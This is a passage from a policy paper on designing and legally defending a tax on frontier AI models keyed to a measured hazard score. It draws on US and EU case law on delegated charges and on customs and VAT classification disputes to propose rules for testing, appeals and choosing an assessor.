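Under the linear schedule, an assessor who raises a model's score from 60 to 70 adds $100 million to the developer's yearly bill. American and European courts have let public bodies use their own judgement in setting large compulsory charges. A developer could still argue that no official should have this much power over what it owes, since legislatures usually set taxes themselves. Courts have been stricter about whether the legislature clearly granted the power and, in Europe, about how well officials explain the bill.

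### Tax, fee or penalty

A tax raises money for public purposes, and the payer need not have done anything wrong or receive anything specific in return. A regulatory fee pays for something the payer receives, such as a licence, or for the cost of supervising the payer. A penalty punishes someone for breaking a rule. The category a charge falls into affects how large it can be and what the state has to prove.

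Suppose a model scores 70 and the assessor spends $8 million testing it.

| Label | What the developer would owe | What the state would need |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | $300 million, under the linear schedule | A law that imposes the tax |
| Fee | About $8 million, the cost of the assessment | A law that allows the fee, and evidence of the cost |
| Penalty | Nothing, unless the developer broke a rule | Proof that it broke the rule |

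A levy meant to match expected harm has to be a tax. An $8 million fee wouldn't deter a release with $300 million in expected harm, and a penalty, like the surcharges Eyal and Arbel propose, wouldn't apply to developers that follow every rule.

The line between taxes and fees isn't always clear. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court described a fee as payment for a benefit that other members of society don't share, while a tax benefits the wider public. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court illustrated the difficulty with deposit insurance, which banks pay for and which helps them attract money but also protects depositors and the financial system. A capability levy is more clearly a tax, because the developer gets little in return for its $300 million.

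The levy's regulatory purpose shouldn't prevent it from counting as a tax. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts calls raising revenue the defining feature of a tax and accepts that taxes can serve regulatory ends. A charge so high that nobody would pay it is harder to defend as a tax because it raises no revenue. The $1 trillion fee that Sammet and Wale imagine would work as a ban and probably raise nothing.

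Calling the levy a tax has a political advantage in the United States. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while other bills often need a supermajority to overcome a filibuster. But reconciliation is for fiscal legislation, and a capability levy also needs non-fiscal rules, such as a duty to give the assessor access to models. Congress might have to pass those rules separately.

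Calling the levy a tax is a disadvantage in the European Union. EU taxes generally need the unanimous agreement of the member states, so one government could block the levy to protect its own AI company. A contribution to a fund for testing models or responding to emergencies might be easier to pass, but the amount such a fund needs could be far less than the expected harm. A single country could also tax models, but developers might stop offering them there.

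### How much Congress can delegate

The American Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine limits how much of it Congress can hand over. In *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court rejected a taxpayer's argument that Congress had less freedom to delegate when it set taxes and customs duties. The Court asked only whether Congress had given officials an "intelligible principle" to follow, the test that courts still use. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline* (1989), a case about charges for pipeline safety, the Court again refused, unanimously, to adopt a stricter test for taxes, and said the same test applied whether the charges were taxes or fees.

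*Consumers' Research* concerned a much larger charge. Telecommunications companies must pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Every quarter, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) divides the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue. If the result is 25 percent, a company with $100 million of revenue owes $25 million. The non-profit Consumers' Research argued that the charge was a tax, so Congress had to set a rate or a numerical cap. The Court rejected the argument six to three.

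Congress had told the FCC to collect an amount "sufficient" for the subsidies, and the majority read this as both a minimum and a maximum. Justice Kagan compared it to asking a friend to order sufficient food for five people, an instruction the friend wouldn't be following by sending 500 boxes of pizza. Congress had also specified who should benefit and what kinds of service the fund could support. The majority thought these limits could be more useful than a numerical cap, since a cap of $5 trillion, for example, would hardly restrain the FCC.

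Congress can't limit a corrective levy by requiring it to be "sufficient", because expected harm doesn't come with a budget for the levy to cover. Congress could instead tell an agency to set the rate equal to the expected external harm. The Court has upheld a similar instruction to set air-quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". But it has also asked whether judges and the public can tell if an agency has followed the law. If the agency charged $10 million a point and a developer claimed that the true harm was $2 million, nobody could show who was right, so it would be safer for Congress to choose the rate.

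Setting the rate in the statute would also answer much of Justice Gorsuch's dissent, which Justices Thomas and Alito joined. As far as Gorsuch could tell, the Court had never approved a law that let an agency levy a domestic tax without a rate set by Congress, except for property taxes whose total Congress had fixed. He noted that the FCC's rate had risen from less than 4 percent in 1998 to nearly 37 percent with no change in the statute. The majority replied that the amount charged had been fairly steady after inflation, at $7.4 billion in 1999 and $8.4 billion in 2024. The rate could rise this much while the amount stayed fairly steady if the revenue it applies to had shrunk.

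With a hazard score, though, a fixed rate gives less protection than it seems to, because the agency can raise every tax bill by rewriting the test. Congress could prevent this by defining two points on the scale, such as zero for what novices achieve with only the internet and 100 for what experts achieve. The agency would then have to keep those definitions whenever it changed the tasks.

The intelligible-principle test is easy to pass. A Harvard Law Review comment, *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), calls it "remarkably lax" and notes that the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both in 1935. One of those statutes let the President approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries with almost no standards to guide him. A law that told an agency only to tax AI models "according to their danger" would give almost as little guidance. The comment also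 notes that four justices had signalled support for a stricter doctrine about six years earlier, so a levy with only the minimum guidance might not be safe for long.

The FCC also relies on a private company to estimate the fund's costs and add up the revenue figures. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed this because the FCC reviews the figures, can change them and has the final say. By the same reasoning, a private laboratory could recommend a hazard score as long as a public agency could review and replace it.

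### An agency needs an explicit power to tax

An agency that already regulates AI could not add a levy on its own initiative. In *Learning Resources*, six justices concluded that a 1977 emergency law letting the President "regulate" imports did not authorise President Trump's tariffs. The government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax, and it conceded that the Securities and Exchange Commission cannot tax the securities trading it regulates. A power to test dangerous models, or even to halt them, would therefore not be enough, and Congress would have to authorise a tax in plain words.

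The six justices disagreed about whether they needed the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear language before concluding that Congress has given away a highly consequential power. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied partly on it. They observed that Congress had delegated tariff powers explicitly and with strict limits, such as a 15 percent cap and a 150-day limit, and had often required an investigation first. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. A statute that explicitly imposes a tax, caps it and sets a procedure should satisfy both groups.

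The decision also mentions that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. A tax that rose when a developer sold access to foreign customers might face a challenge on that ground. A tax triggered by a model's first use, wherever its customers are, would be less vulnerable to that challenge.

Even with an explicit power to tax, developers and the agency would disagree about what the statute meant. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts must interpret statutes using their own independent judgement. This can matter a great deal. In the universal-service case, according to Gorsuch, the FCC had held for nearly two decades that it must consider all the statutory criteria for subsidising a service but that a service need not meet each one. The majority read the criteria as mandatory and relied on that reading to uphold the scheme.

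If a law taxed a model's ability to give "material assistance" with a biological attack, an agency might count help with growing ordinary cells, and a court could decide that Congress did not mean to include that. A court would probably be more willing to leave questions of fact to the testers, such as whether novices completed 34 percent of the tasks. Congress would reduce disputes about the law's meaning by writing more of the definition itself.

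### What the statute should fix

The table shows one way to divide the work, using the linear schedule and the cap on safeguard credits from earlier examples.

| Part of the levy | Fixed in the statute | Left to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | Biology, cybersecurity and autonomy | The kinds of task in each |
| Scale | The meaning of 0 and 100 | The tasks, tools and number of attempts |
| Rate | $10 million for each point above 40 | Nothing |
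| Ceiling | $600 million a year for each model | Nothing |
| Safeguards | A maximum credit of 85 percent | How much credit the evidence supports |
| Changes to the test | The notice that developers must get | New tasks on the same scale |

Congress could write each chemical's ozone factor into law, but it can't pass an act for every new model. It also can't write the test tasks into law, because models may solve them all within months. *Consumers' Research* supports leaving such details to a regulator. The statute in that case described universal service as an "evolving" level of service that the FCC would redefine as technology advanced. The majority accepted this because the criteria for choosing services stayed the same.

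Congress may be slow to correct a fixed rate. If the harm from each point halved, developers would pay twice what they should until Congress acted. As a compromise, Congress could let the agency move the rate between, say, $5 million and $15 million a point after a public hearing. The majority in *Consumers' Research* would probably accept that. The three dissenters might not, although the upper limit would prevent the kind of increase that troubled them.

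### Risk-based charges on European banks

The closest European precedent is the charge on banks that finances the Single Resolution Fund, which pays for dealing with failing banks. The charge depends partly on an official rating of how risky each bank is. Banks contributed every year from 2016 to 2023, the deadline for the fund to hold at least 1 percent of the deposits that guarantee schemes cover. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, calculates the contributions, and national authorities collect them.

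The Board sorts banks into "bins" on various measures of risk and uses the results to calculate a multiplier for each bank. The banks must together pay a yearly target amount, so each bank's bill depends on the others' risk. Suppose two banks of equal size must pay €100 million between them, and their multipliers should be 1.5 and 1. The riskier bank owes €60 million and the safer one €40 million. If officials mistakenly give both a multiplier of 1, each pays €50 million. The safer bank has then overpaid by €10 million, but it can't find the mistake without seeing the other bank's confidential figures.

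Landesbank Baden-Württemberg was one of three German banks that challenged their contributions for 2017 in court. The decision setting the contributions covered about 3,500 institutions, according to Finance Finland's *EU General Court’s stern judgement*. In September 2020 the General Court, which hears such cases first, annulled the decision for all three banks. It called the calculation "inherently opaque", according to GlobalCapital's *EU Court backs banks suing Single Resolution Board over fund contributions*. It also held that Landesbank Baden-Württemberg should have had enough information to verify its bill, and that parts of the underlying regulation were unlawful.

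The Court of Justice of the European Union decided the appeal in *Commission v Landesbank Baden-Württemberg and Single Resolution Board* (2021), the most useful ruling for a capability levy. It held that a payer need not always be able to check the exact sum, because the Board had to balance its duty to give reasons against its duty to protect other banks' business secrets. A bank needed only to know the method and understand, in essence, how officials had treated its situation relative to other banks'. The Court also overturned the finding that the regulation was unlawful, so the system of sorting banks by risk stayed in place.

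The bank still won because the Board could have disclosed the boundaries of each bin without revealing anybody's secrets, but hadn't. The Court annulled the decision as it applied to that bank. The Board had six months to adopt a new one, according to MLex's *Landesbank Baden-Württemberg resolution-fee quash must be carefully considered, SRB says* (2021). The judges acknowledged that a bank with only anonymised data about its rivals can't catch every error. But it can confirm that officials used its own figures, notice implausible figures and decide whether to sue. If it sues, a court can demand the confidential data.

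The litigation continued despite better explanations of the bins. The General Court annulled the 2021 contributions of six French banks and Landesbank Baden-Württemberg because the Single Resolution Board had not properly explained that year's overall target (Agence Europe's *General Court annuls Single Resolution Board's decision concerning 2021 contributions*). The Board stressed that the judges had found no flaw in the substance of its decisions. Three more banks won in January 2024 because the Board had given inadequate reasons, but the General Court kept the decisions in effect for up to six months (Agence Europe's *General Court of EU annuls three decisions on bank contributions*, 2024).

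The 2022 contributions failed for a more serious reason, which was that the General Court found the calculation itself unlawful, according to a court press release reposted by Lawyers Week. MLex's *EU bank-resolution authority erred in calculating bank levies, court opinion says* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice but can't bind it, concluded that the Board must not exceed an annual cap of 12.5 percent of the target. Eight yearly payments at that rate add up to the whole target, so the Board couldn't catch up if it collected too little one year. He also thought that the Council, which represents the member states, had exceeded its powers when it set the method for calculating individual contributions. A ceiling in an AI levy could create the same problem if the legislature also required the levy to raise a certain sum.

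Winning in court has brought the banks less money than one might expect. After three banks overturned their 2016 contributions, the Single Resolution Board said that they still had to pay. In November 2025, BNP Paribas lost a refund case when the Court of Justice confirmed that the Single Resolution Fund can't return contributions it has received (MLex's *BNP Paribas loses EU court challenge over Single Resolution Fund payment* (2025)). The fund reached its target, and its chair announced in February 2024 that the annual demands would stop, according to Euronews (2024). But the litigation lasted for years, and the General Court of the European Union's *Hypo Vorarlberg Bank AG v Single Resolution Board* (2025) dealt with contributions from nine years earlier.

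An AI assessor could avoid many of these defeats by publishing its formula and thresholds and giving each developer its results in every domain. The linear levy is simpler than the bank charge because one developer's bill doesn't depend on another's score. It would if the levy charged only for points above the best model already available. Anonymising the scores would then do little to hide them, because there are so few frontier developers. If only two companies had models above 60 and the assessor published their average score of 75, the company that scored 70 could work out that its rival had scored 80.

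The test tasks are the most important secrets in a capability levy, because publishing them could help attackers and would let developers train their models on them. The Landesbank judgment suggests that an EU assessor could withhold the tasks if it explained the method well and let judges see the confidential material. The analogy is imperfect because the Court was protecting companies' business secrets rather than an official test.

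### Whether danger is too uncertain to tax

A law can define a hazard score exactly without settling how much harm each point represents, which would answer a developer who argued that "dangerous" is too uncertain a word to base a tax on. For example, a statute could tax the improvement in novices' success on a set of tasks, measured in a prescribed way. If the tasks predicted real attacks poorly, the tax would be badly designed, but taxpayers would still know what it was charged on.

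American charges with much vaguer standards have also survived. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation sets banks' insurance charges "after giving due consideration" to the reserves its fund needs. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charges banks what it finds "necessary or appropriate" to do its job. The U.S. Supreme Court said that a rule requiring numerical limits would put both laws in doubt, and treated this as a reason not to adopt the rule.

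These comparisons are imperfect because a bank's deposits and a telephone company's revenue exist before any official looks at them, while a hazard score depends on the tasks, tools and attempts that testers choose. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed that the software around a model can more than double the tax bill. An official who could choose that software after seeing the results would in effect set the tax.

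In Australia, a tax must not be arbitrary or incontestable, and in Britain, people should be taxed by law, not at an official's discretion. An assessor who chose the testing software separately for each developer, with no rule to follow, would violate both principles. A levy would be easiest to defend if a published rule on elicitation applied to every developer and developers had a real chance to challenge their scores. Expert judgement would still affect the scores, but a developer could point to the rule if the experts broke it.

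A tax that applies whenever tests can't rule out a high score would be the hardest version to defend. Repeating the same test may not rule one out, as with METR's time-horizon test of GPT-5.6 Sol. The developer could then contest the bill in theory but would have no way of winning. Basing the tax on the assessor's best estimate, and letting the developer challenge the evidence, would give the developer an estimate to disprove.

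## How assessments would be disputed: lessons from customs and excise

Under the tiered schedule, a developer that proves its model scores 60 instead of 61 saves $200 million a year. Customs duties also depend on the category an official chooses for a product, and importers have gone to court over that choice for much smaller sums.

### How customs classification works

The United States publishes a tariff schedule that sorts imported goods into broad headings and narrower subheadings with different rates of duty. Officials classify goods by applying interpretation rules in a fixed order. They start with the wording of the headings and the attached notes, and use the later rules only if that wording doesn't settle the classification. Under one later rule, they choose the more specific of two headings that both fit.

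An importer can ask Customs for a binding ruling before shipping. Otherwise, Customs classifies the goods after they arrive, and an importer that disagrees can file a protest. If Customs rejects the protest, the importer can sue in the Court of International Trade and then appeal. The judges decide what the words of a category mean, which is a question of law, and whether the product fits them, which is a question of fact.

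The law presumes that Customs chose the right category, so the importer has to prove otherwise. But in *Toy Biz, Inc. v. United States* (2003), Judge Barzilay points out that this presumption covers only the facts, and judges decide for themselves what the tariff's terms mean.

### Dolls or toys

Toy Biz imported plastic figures of the X-Men and other Marvel comic characters from China. Customs classified them as dolls and charged a 12 percent duty. The company argued that they were toys representing "non-human creatures", which would have lowered the duty to 6.8 percent and saved it $52,000 for every $1 million of figures. About 90 figures were in dispute at first, according to an earlier opinion by Judge Ridgway.

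By the end, the two sides agreed on what the figures were but still disagreed about the legal definition of dolls as "representing only human beings". Customs pointed to the figures' faces, muscles and clothes, and Toy Biz to their claws, wings and tentacles. Barzilay consulted a dictionary, the packaging and popular culture, and decided that even one non-human feature meant a figure wasn't a doll. She called Mole Man, a stout character with troll-like features, "truly a close call", but classified him as a toy too. Toy Biz lost only on Jumpsie, a battery-powered figure of a girl that bounced on a trampoline.

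Kidscreen's *Quick Hits* (2003) reported that the company would get money back after six years in court. By then all toys entered the country duty-free, so the distinction affected only past imports.

A capability levy could produce the same kind of dispute if its top tier covered models that give novices "substantial" help with a biological weapon. Both sides could accept every test result and still disagree about whether the help was substantial. A numerical threshold would avoid that argument.

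### A van with seats to throw away

Ford built its Transit Connect vans in Turkey. The American duty is 2.5 percent on vehicles "principally designed" to carry people and 25 percent on vehicles for goods, so the duty on a $20,000 van would be either $500 or $5,000. Ford shipped its cargo vans with rear seats and declared them as passenger vehicles. Before the vans left the port, Ford's contractor removed the seats and fitted a flat floor.

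U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *HQ H220856* (2013) put Ford's vans in the 25 percent duty category. The U.S. Court of International Trade sided with Ford in 2017, but the appeal court reversed that decision. In *Ford Motor Company v. United States*, Judge Wallach (2019) accepted that the van's engine, chassis and side doors suited passengers, but he called the rear seats a "sham". They had no headrests and could be removed in less than a minute. Before building the vans, Ford had arranged to discard all of these seats, and it advertised the vehicle in brochures as a cargo van.

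The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2020 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Ford Motor Co. v. United States*). In 2024 Ford paid $365 million to settle claims that it had misclassified and undervalued hundreds of thousands of vans (Justice Department, *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty*). Ford admitted no liability (The Financial Express, *Ford to pay $365m in US import tariff evasion case*, 2024).

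Designing a product to qualify for a lower rate is still legal. The customs-law blog post *CAFC Orders U-Turn in Ford Transit Case* (2019) calls this "tariff engineering" and stresses that the ruling didn't change the law on it. Customs normally judges goods by their condition on arrival, but the court could consider Ford's plans because the words "principally designed" refer to intended use. If the rate had depended only on whether a van had rear seats, Ford would probably have won.

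A developer could similarly submit a model without its hacking tools and add them the day after the test. To prevent this, the law should let the assessor consider release plans, contracts and advertisements as well as the model it receives.

### Cakes and biscuits

Britain charges no value-added tax (VAT) on cakes, even those covered in chocolate, but taxes chocolate-covered biscuits at the standard rate, now 20 percent. A Jaffa Cake is a small disc of sponge partly covered in chocolate. The tax office had treated it as a cake since VAT began, then decided it was a biscuit. The manufacturer appealed, in a case that *Have your cake and eat it too?* (Coleridge and Darbro, 2019) dates to 1991.

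HMRC's manual *VAT Food* lists the evidence on whether Jaffa Cakes were cakes or biscuits. They were the size of biscuits, came in similar packets and usually sat beside biscuits in shops. But they were made from a sponge batter, felt soft and went hard when stale, whereas biscuits go soft. The tribunal gave little weight to the name. It found that the product had characteristics of both but was enough like a cake to escape the tax. In an earlier case, Chocolate Dundees, a shortcake with a chocolate base, were held to be taxable.

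Nobody had said in advance how much each characteristic should count, so each new product could start another dispute. In a later case about flapjacks and brownies, the tribunal held a taste test, according to PQ Magazine's *Flapjacks crumble under HMRC pressure*. Tax Adviser's *Marshmallow pies* describes a 2026 case about whether large marshmallows count as confectionery. A levy that let officials judge a model's danger by overall impression would invite similar appeals, so the law should state how much weight each kind of evidence gets.

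### Sugar by colour and by laboratory test

Singerman (2007), in *A Doubt is at Best an Unsafe Standard*, reports that the sugar duty brought in between a sixth and a fifth of the American government's revenue in the late nineteenth century. Congress wanted to tax purer sugar more heavily, so in 1861 it adopted a Dutch scale that graded sugar by colour, with low numbers for dark sugar and high numbers for nearly white sugar. New manufacturing methods then allowed producers to make sugar that was both dark and pure.

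In 1879 the Treasury told its officers to test dark sugar with a polariscope, which measures sugar content by how far a solution rotates polarised light, and to move the sugar to a higher grade if it was too pure for its colour. An importer named Welsh sued to recover the extra duty it had paid. Its sugar was dark enough for the lowest rate of 1.75 cents a pound, but officers had charged 2 or 2.25 cents. With a 25 percent surcharge, the duty on a million pounds would have been $21,875 at the lowest rate, $25,000 at 2 cents and $28,125 at 2.25 cents.

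In *Merritt v. Welsh*, the Supreme Court sided with the importer. Justice Bradley reasoned that Congress had chosen to test sugar by colour, perhaps mistakenly, and that only Congress could change the test. He answered the complaint that producers darkened sugar on purpose by asking, "has not a manufacturer a right to make his goods as he pleases?" The Treasury had to refund millions of dollars, and Congress adopted the polariscope in 1883.

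Importers and officials then argued about how to use the instrument. Boston merchants complained that New York's readings were too low and drew trade away from their port. Investigators found that the New York examiner, Edward Sherer, ran several tests on each sample and reported the lowest. Smaller refiners also complained that larger rivals influenced the people who took and tested the samples, according to *Corruption and Control in the Nineteenth-Century Sugar Trade*.

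In 1897 the Treasury began correcting sugar purity readings for temperature, adding 0.3 percentage points for every 10 degrees Celsius above the instrument's standard temperature. Some refined sugar then tested at more than 100 percent pure, and a government tester admitted to recording such results as 100 because the real figures wouldn't "look well". In *Bartram Bros. v. United States* (1903), Judge Townsend accepted that the corrections generally made the results more accurate but ruled for the importers because Congress had not authorised the change.

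The government won on appeal. In *United States v. Bartram Bros*, the only question for Lacombe (1904) was whether Congress had meant the particular method that traders used. A later case, *United States v. Lueder*, explains that Congress had left the method to the Treasury. The Treasury thus lost when it replaced Congress's test but won when it changed how that test was carried out. This supports writing the scale of a capability levy into the statute and leaving the choice of tasks and tools to the assessor.

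### What developers would contest

The first argument would often be about which version the assessor tested. Barzilay noticed that her sample of Mole Man had purple hair while the packaging showed brown, and said it would be arbitrary to let the category depend on which sample she had. With AI models, a small difference between versions can change the tax. A model that scores 57 alone and 64 with a tool that some customers receive would owe either $50 million or $250 million under the tiered tax, depending on which version was tested. A rule could require the assessor to test the most capable version that any customer can get.

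Developers would also dispute the tools and time allowed. If the testers had too little computing time, the assessor might add five points to the score. A model that scored 97 would then score 102, which is as impossible as the sugar that was more than 100 percent pure. Townsend suggested that the government simply test sugar at the standard temperature. Similarly, if a test fell short of the published conditions, the assessor should repeat it under those conditions instead of adjusting the score.

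The choice of comparison user could matter even more. The table applies the earlier hazard formula to invented results for one model, with experts completing 70 percent of the tasks in every case.

| Comparison user | Success without the model | Success with the model | Hazard score | Tiered bill ($ million) | Linear bill ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with the internet | 10% | 34% | 40 | 50 | 0 |
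| Novice with the internet and an older free model | 22% | 34% | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Biology graduate with the internet | 30% | 58% | 70 | 250 | 300 |

There is a case for each row. Novices are the largest group, people already have access to older free models, and graduates may be more likely to succeed in an attack. The law has to choose one row or specify how to combine them. Otherwise, every developer will argue for the comparison that gives it the lowest tax bill.

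Borderline results would cause trouble even if everyone accepted the test. The 1897 tariff charged three cents a gallon on certain sugar syrups testing "not above fifty-six degrees" and six cents on those testing "fifty-six degrees and above", as quoted in a 1906 decision, also called *United States v. Lueder*, from the U.S. Circuit Court for the Southern District of New York. A reading of exactly 56 fell into both categories. By contrast, the rule for vans is clear that one equally suited to people and goods goes in the 25 percent category, according to the U.S. government's *Government Response Ford Motor Co. v. United States*.

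A tiered capability levy would need a similar rule for ties and a rule for rounding. If the assessor rounded scores to whole numbers, the levy would be $50 million for a score of 60.4 and $250 million for a score of 60.6, even though measurement error could easily exceed that 0.2-point difference.

### Where the comparison with customs fails

Barzilay could describe every figure in public without making the toys less useful. In a dispute over a capability test, the tasks have to stay secret, and even publishing the judgment may be dangerous. If a judge explained exactly why a model's advice on growing a virus counted as help, attackers could use that explanation.

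AI models may also change during a dispute. Barzilay ruled in 2003 on toys that had arrived in 1994, and the toys hadn't changed. A developer may update a model within weeks, so a ruling on the April version may be of little use in assessing the June one. The developer would still owe the tax for April, which is another reason to make developers keep a copy of each model they submit, along with its tools.

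When investigators sought the true value of a quartz plate used to calibrate sugar instruments, they received answers of 99.05, 99.12 and 99.42, though the plate presumably had only one true value. An AI model's score, however, depends on elicitation, so two laboratories could report 66 and 58 for the same model and both be right. The judge should then ask which laboratory followed the published method, because asking which expert is more believable won't settle the dispute.

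### A workable procedure

The table sets out one possible procedure, with illustrative time limits.

| Stage | What it settles | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Advance ruling | How the rules apply to a planned model | 60 days from the request |
| Protest | Which parts of the assessment the developer disputes | 30 days from the bill |
| Technical panel | Whether the tasks were sound and the testers followed the method | 90 days from the protest |
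| Court | What the law means and whether the process was fair | 12 months from the panel's decision |

A dispute that went through every stage after the bill would last about 16 months. Ford's dispute took eight and a half years, from the van's arrival to the Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case.

Before training or release, a developer could request an advance ruling on which version of its model the assessor will test, with which tools and against which comparison user. The ruling would bind the assessor as long as the model matched the developer's description, but it could not guarantee a score for an untested model. Developers that expected an unwelcome ruling might not ask for one, so the law could waive penalties for those that ask and then follow the ruling. In Ford's case, the port requested the 2013 ruling, nearly four years after the imports began.

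The assessor should publish summaries of its rulings, without sensitive details, so that it treats similar models alike. Barzilay found that Customs had classified trolls as toys but an elf as a doll, and she couldn't see how it reconciled the two classifications.

**The technical panel.** Three independent specialists could inspect the evidence and order another test. Sugar traders settled disagreements between their two tests with a third. A levy could use the average of the assessor's result and the third test's result, with the developer's own result serving only as grounds for a retest. It shouldn't use the middle of the three results, because the developer could always submit a very low figure, which would make the middle result the lower of the other two. If each of those has a standard error of 4 points, the lower one will on average be about 2.3 points below the true score. The assessor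 should also be able to request a retest when a score looks too low, or the panel would mostly correct errors that raise developers' bills.

**Secret evidence.** The developer's outside experts could examine the tasks in a secure room, after agreeing not to share them and not to work on the developer's training for a fixed period. As in the European bank cases, the judge should be able to see everything, but the public judgment would leave out the dangerous details. To limit leaks, the experts could first see a random 30 of the 150 tasks. If 30 of the 150 were faulty, the sample would almost certainly include at least one. If only three were faulty, the chance would be about half, but if the score is the percentage of tasks passed, those three could change it by no more than 2 points. The panel could let the experts see the rest if the sample revealed a problem or the score was close to a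 threshold.

**Payment during an appeal.** A developer that could keep a disputed $200 million for 16 months without paying interest would gain about $13 million at 5 percent a year, so it would have a reason to appeal even with no chance of winning. Making it pay first, as Welsh did, removes that reason but could bankrupt a start-up before the panel hears its case. As a compromise, the developer could pay the undisputed part and provide a bank guarantee for the rest, with the loser paying interest. The law must also guarantee refunds, because European banks have not always got their money back after winning in court.

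The assessor should bear the burden of proving that it followed the published method, since it holds the tasks and testing records. The developer would then have to show that the score is more likely than not to be wrong. Requiring the developer to show that the score is clearly wrong would discourage weak appeals, but a developer could then owe the higher tax even if the panel thought its model probably belonged in the lower tier. As in customs cases, the panel should not presume that either side's reading of the law is correct. The state should have to prove any accusation that a developer deliberately hid a capability.

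**Reopening old assessments.** The tax office doubted its original decision on Jaffa Cakes from the start and later reversed it. An assessor should also be able to change how it interprets the rules but, as with most corrections to a faulty test, only for future bills. It could still collect back-tax for hidden evidence, or for inadequate testing within a fixed number of years.

### Detailed rules and redesign

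Detailed rules would prevent many of these disputes, but they also make a test easier to design around. Anyone with a set of Dutch samples could grade sugar by colour, and a producer could lower the duty by making its sugar darker. The vaguer words "principally designed" stopped Ford from lowering its duty with disposable seats, but only after years of litigation.

Filtering dangerous papers out of the training data reduces the danger as well as the tax, so not all redesign is avoidance. The best compromise is probably to publish the method in enough detail for developers to estimate their bills, but keep the tasks secret. Developers could still lower their tax with changes that are easy to reverse. The law could let the assessor ignore a change if someone could undo it for less than, say, 1 percent of the yearly tax it saves. For a change that moves a model from the top tier to the middle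 one, the limit would be $2 million.

That rule would cause disputes about the cost of restoring a capability, and some developers would aim for a cost just above the limit. But even they would need something more durable than a setting they could switch back after the test.

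## Who should do the assessing

A capability levy needs someone to test each model, someone to send the bill and someone to hear appeals. One body could do all three, but the United States usually divides the work when a charge depends on a technical measurement. It would probably have to do the same for an AI levy, because the people who know how to test models work in small government institutes and private companies that have no power to tax.

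### How other charges divide the work

| Scheme | Who measures | Who handles the money | Who hears disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas guzzler tax | Carmakers, with checks by the EPA | Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | The EPA on ratings, the IRS and courts on the tax |
| Clean hydrogen credit | Producers, using an Energy Department model, with checks by private verifiers | IRS | The IRS and courts |
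| Deposit insurance | Bank supervisors | Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | The supervisor on ratings, the FDIC on the bill |

The gas guzzler tax charges carmakers and importers between $1,000 and $7,700 for each passenger car rated below 22.5 miles per gallon. Carmakers run most of the tests themselves, and the EPA repeats some of them in its own laboratory. These checks matter because carmakers can overstate fuel economy. In 2014 Hyundai and Kia agreed to pay a $100 million penalty for doing so on about 1.2 million vehicles. But the tax's biggest weakness is its scope rather than its testing. Congress left light trucks out of the 1978 law, and the SUVs and pickups in that category now far outsell cars.

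The hydrogen credit is a subsidy, but it works much like a tax on a measured hazard. It pays up to $3 per kilogram of hydrogen, depending on the greenhouse gases its production releases. The producer enters its data into a model from Argonne National Laboratory, a private verifier checks the entries, and the producer claims the credit on its tax return. The verifier's fee can't depend on the value of the credit. The schedule has a large notch. A plant that meets the wage rules earns $3 a kilogram if it emits 0.44 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilogram of hydrogen, but about $1 if it emits 0.46. For a plant making 50 million kilograms a year, the difference is about $100 million a year.

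Congress created the clean hydrogen tax credit in August 2022 without settling how to count emissions from grid electricity. The Treasury didn't finish the rules until January 2025, and six months later Congress shortened the time producers had to start building. If a levy law left the standard for eliciting a model's capabilities to later rules, developers could spend years not knowing what they would owe.

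Supervisors rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, management, liquidity and other qualities. The FDIC combines these ratings with financial data to set each bank's charge for deposit insurance. The ratings are confidential, so outsiders can't check them, and they can be slow to reflect danger. Supervisors rated Silicon Valley Bank satisfactory overall until the summer of 2022, and it failed the following March. Congress caused a longer failure between 1996 and 2006 by largely barring the FDIC from charging sound, well-rated banks while its fund was big enough. As a result, more than 90 percent of banks paid nothing.

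A carmaker needs the EPA's approval to sell a car, a bank can't turn its examiners away, and a hydrogen producer can't claim the tax credit without a verified emissions figure. The British and American AI institutes have no comparable power to make developers cooperate.

### Four candidates

This is how the candidates compare in late 2026.

| | Tax agency | Government AI institute | Private auditor | Insurer |
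|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise in AI testing | Very little | High, but few staff | Varies widely | Some in cybersecurity, little in biology |
| Access to models | Can demand records | Voluntary in Britain and the US, compulsory in the EU | By contract | By contract |
| Independence | High | High from developers, lower from ministers | Low if developers choose and pay | High while its own money is at risk |
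| Speed | Slow | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Accountability | Appeals and courts | Mostly to ministers | Depends on licensing | To owners and insurance regulators |
| Power to collect | Yes | No | No | Premiums only |

A tax agency is the obvious body to bill companies. Faivre and Cen point out that governments already know how to assess, collect, audit and enforce taxes, and that companies already know how to file and pay them. They also warn that governments struggle to compete with private companies for AI talent. A tax office would probably struggle more than a research institute, because skilled testers are unlikely to want a career at the IRS.

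American law tightly restricts what the IRS can share from a taxpayer's file. Those limits would protect developers' secrets, but they could also keep a dangerous test result from the officials who need to act on it. The levy law would need an exception for those officials.

### The public institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government tester, with an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government pledged another £120 million in October 2026. The institute has found many of the vulnerabilities that developers list in their system cards, but it has no direct regulatory powers. In October the government was examining "stronger legal protections" against AI risks, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*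 (2026), but that is still far from a right to inspect models.

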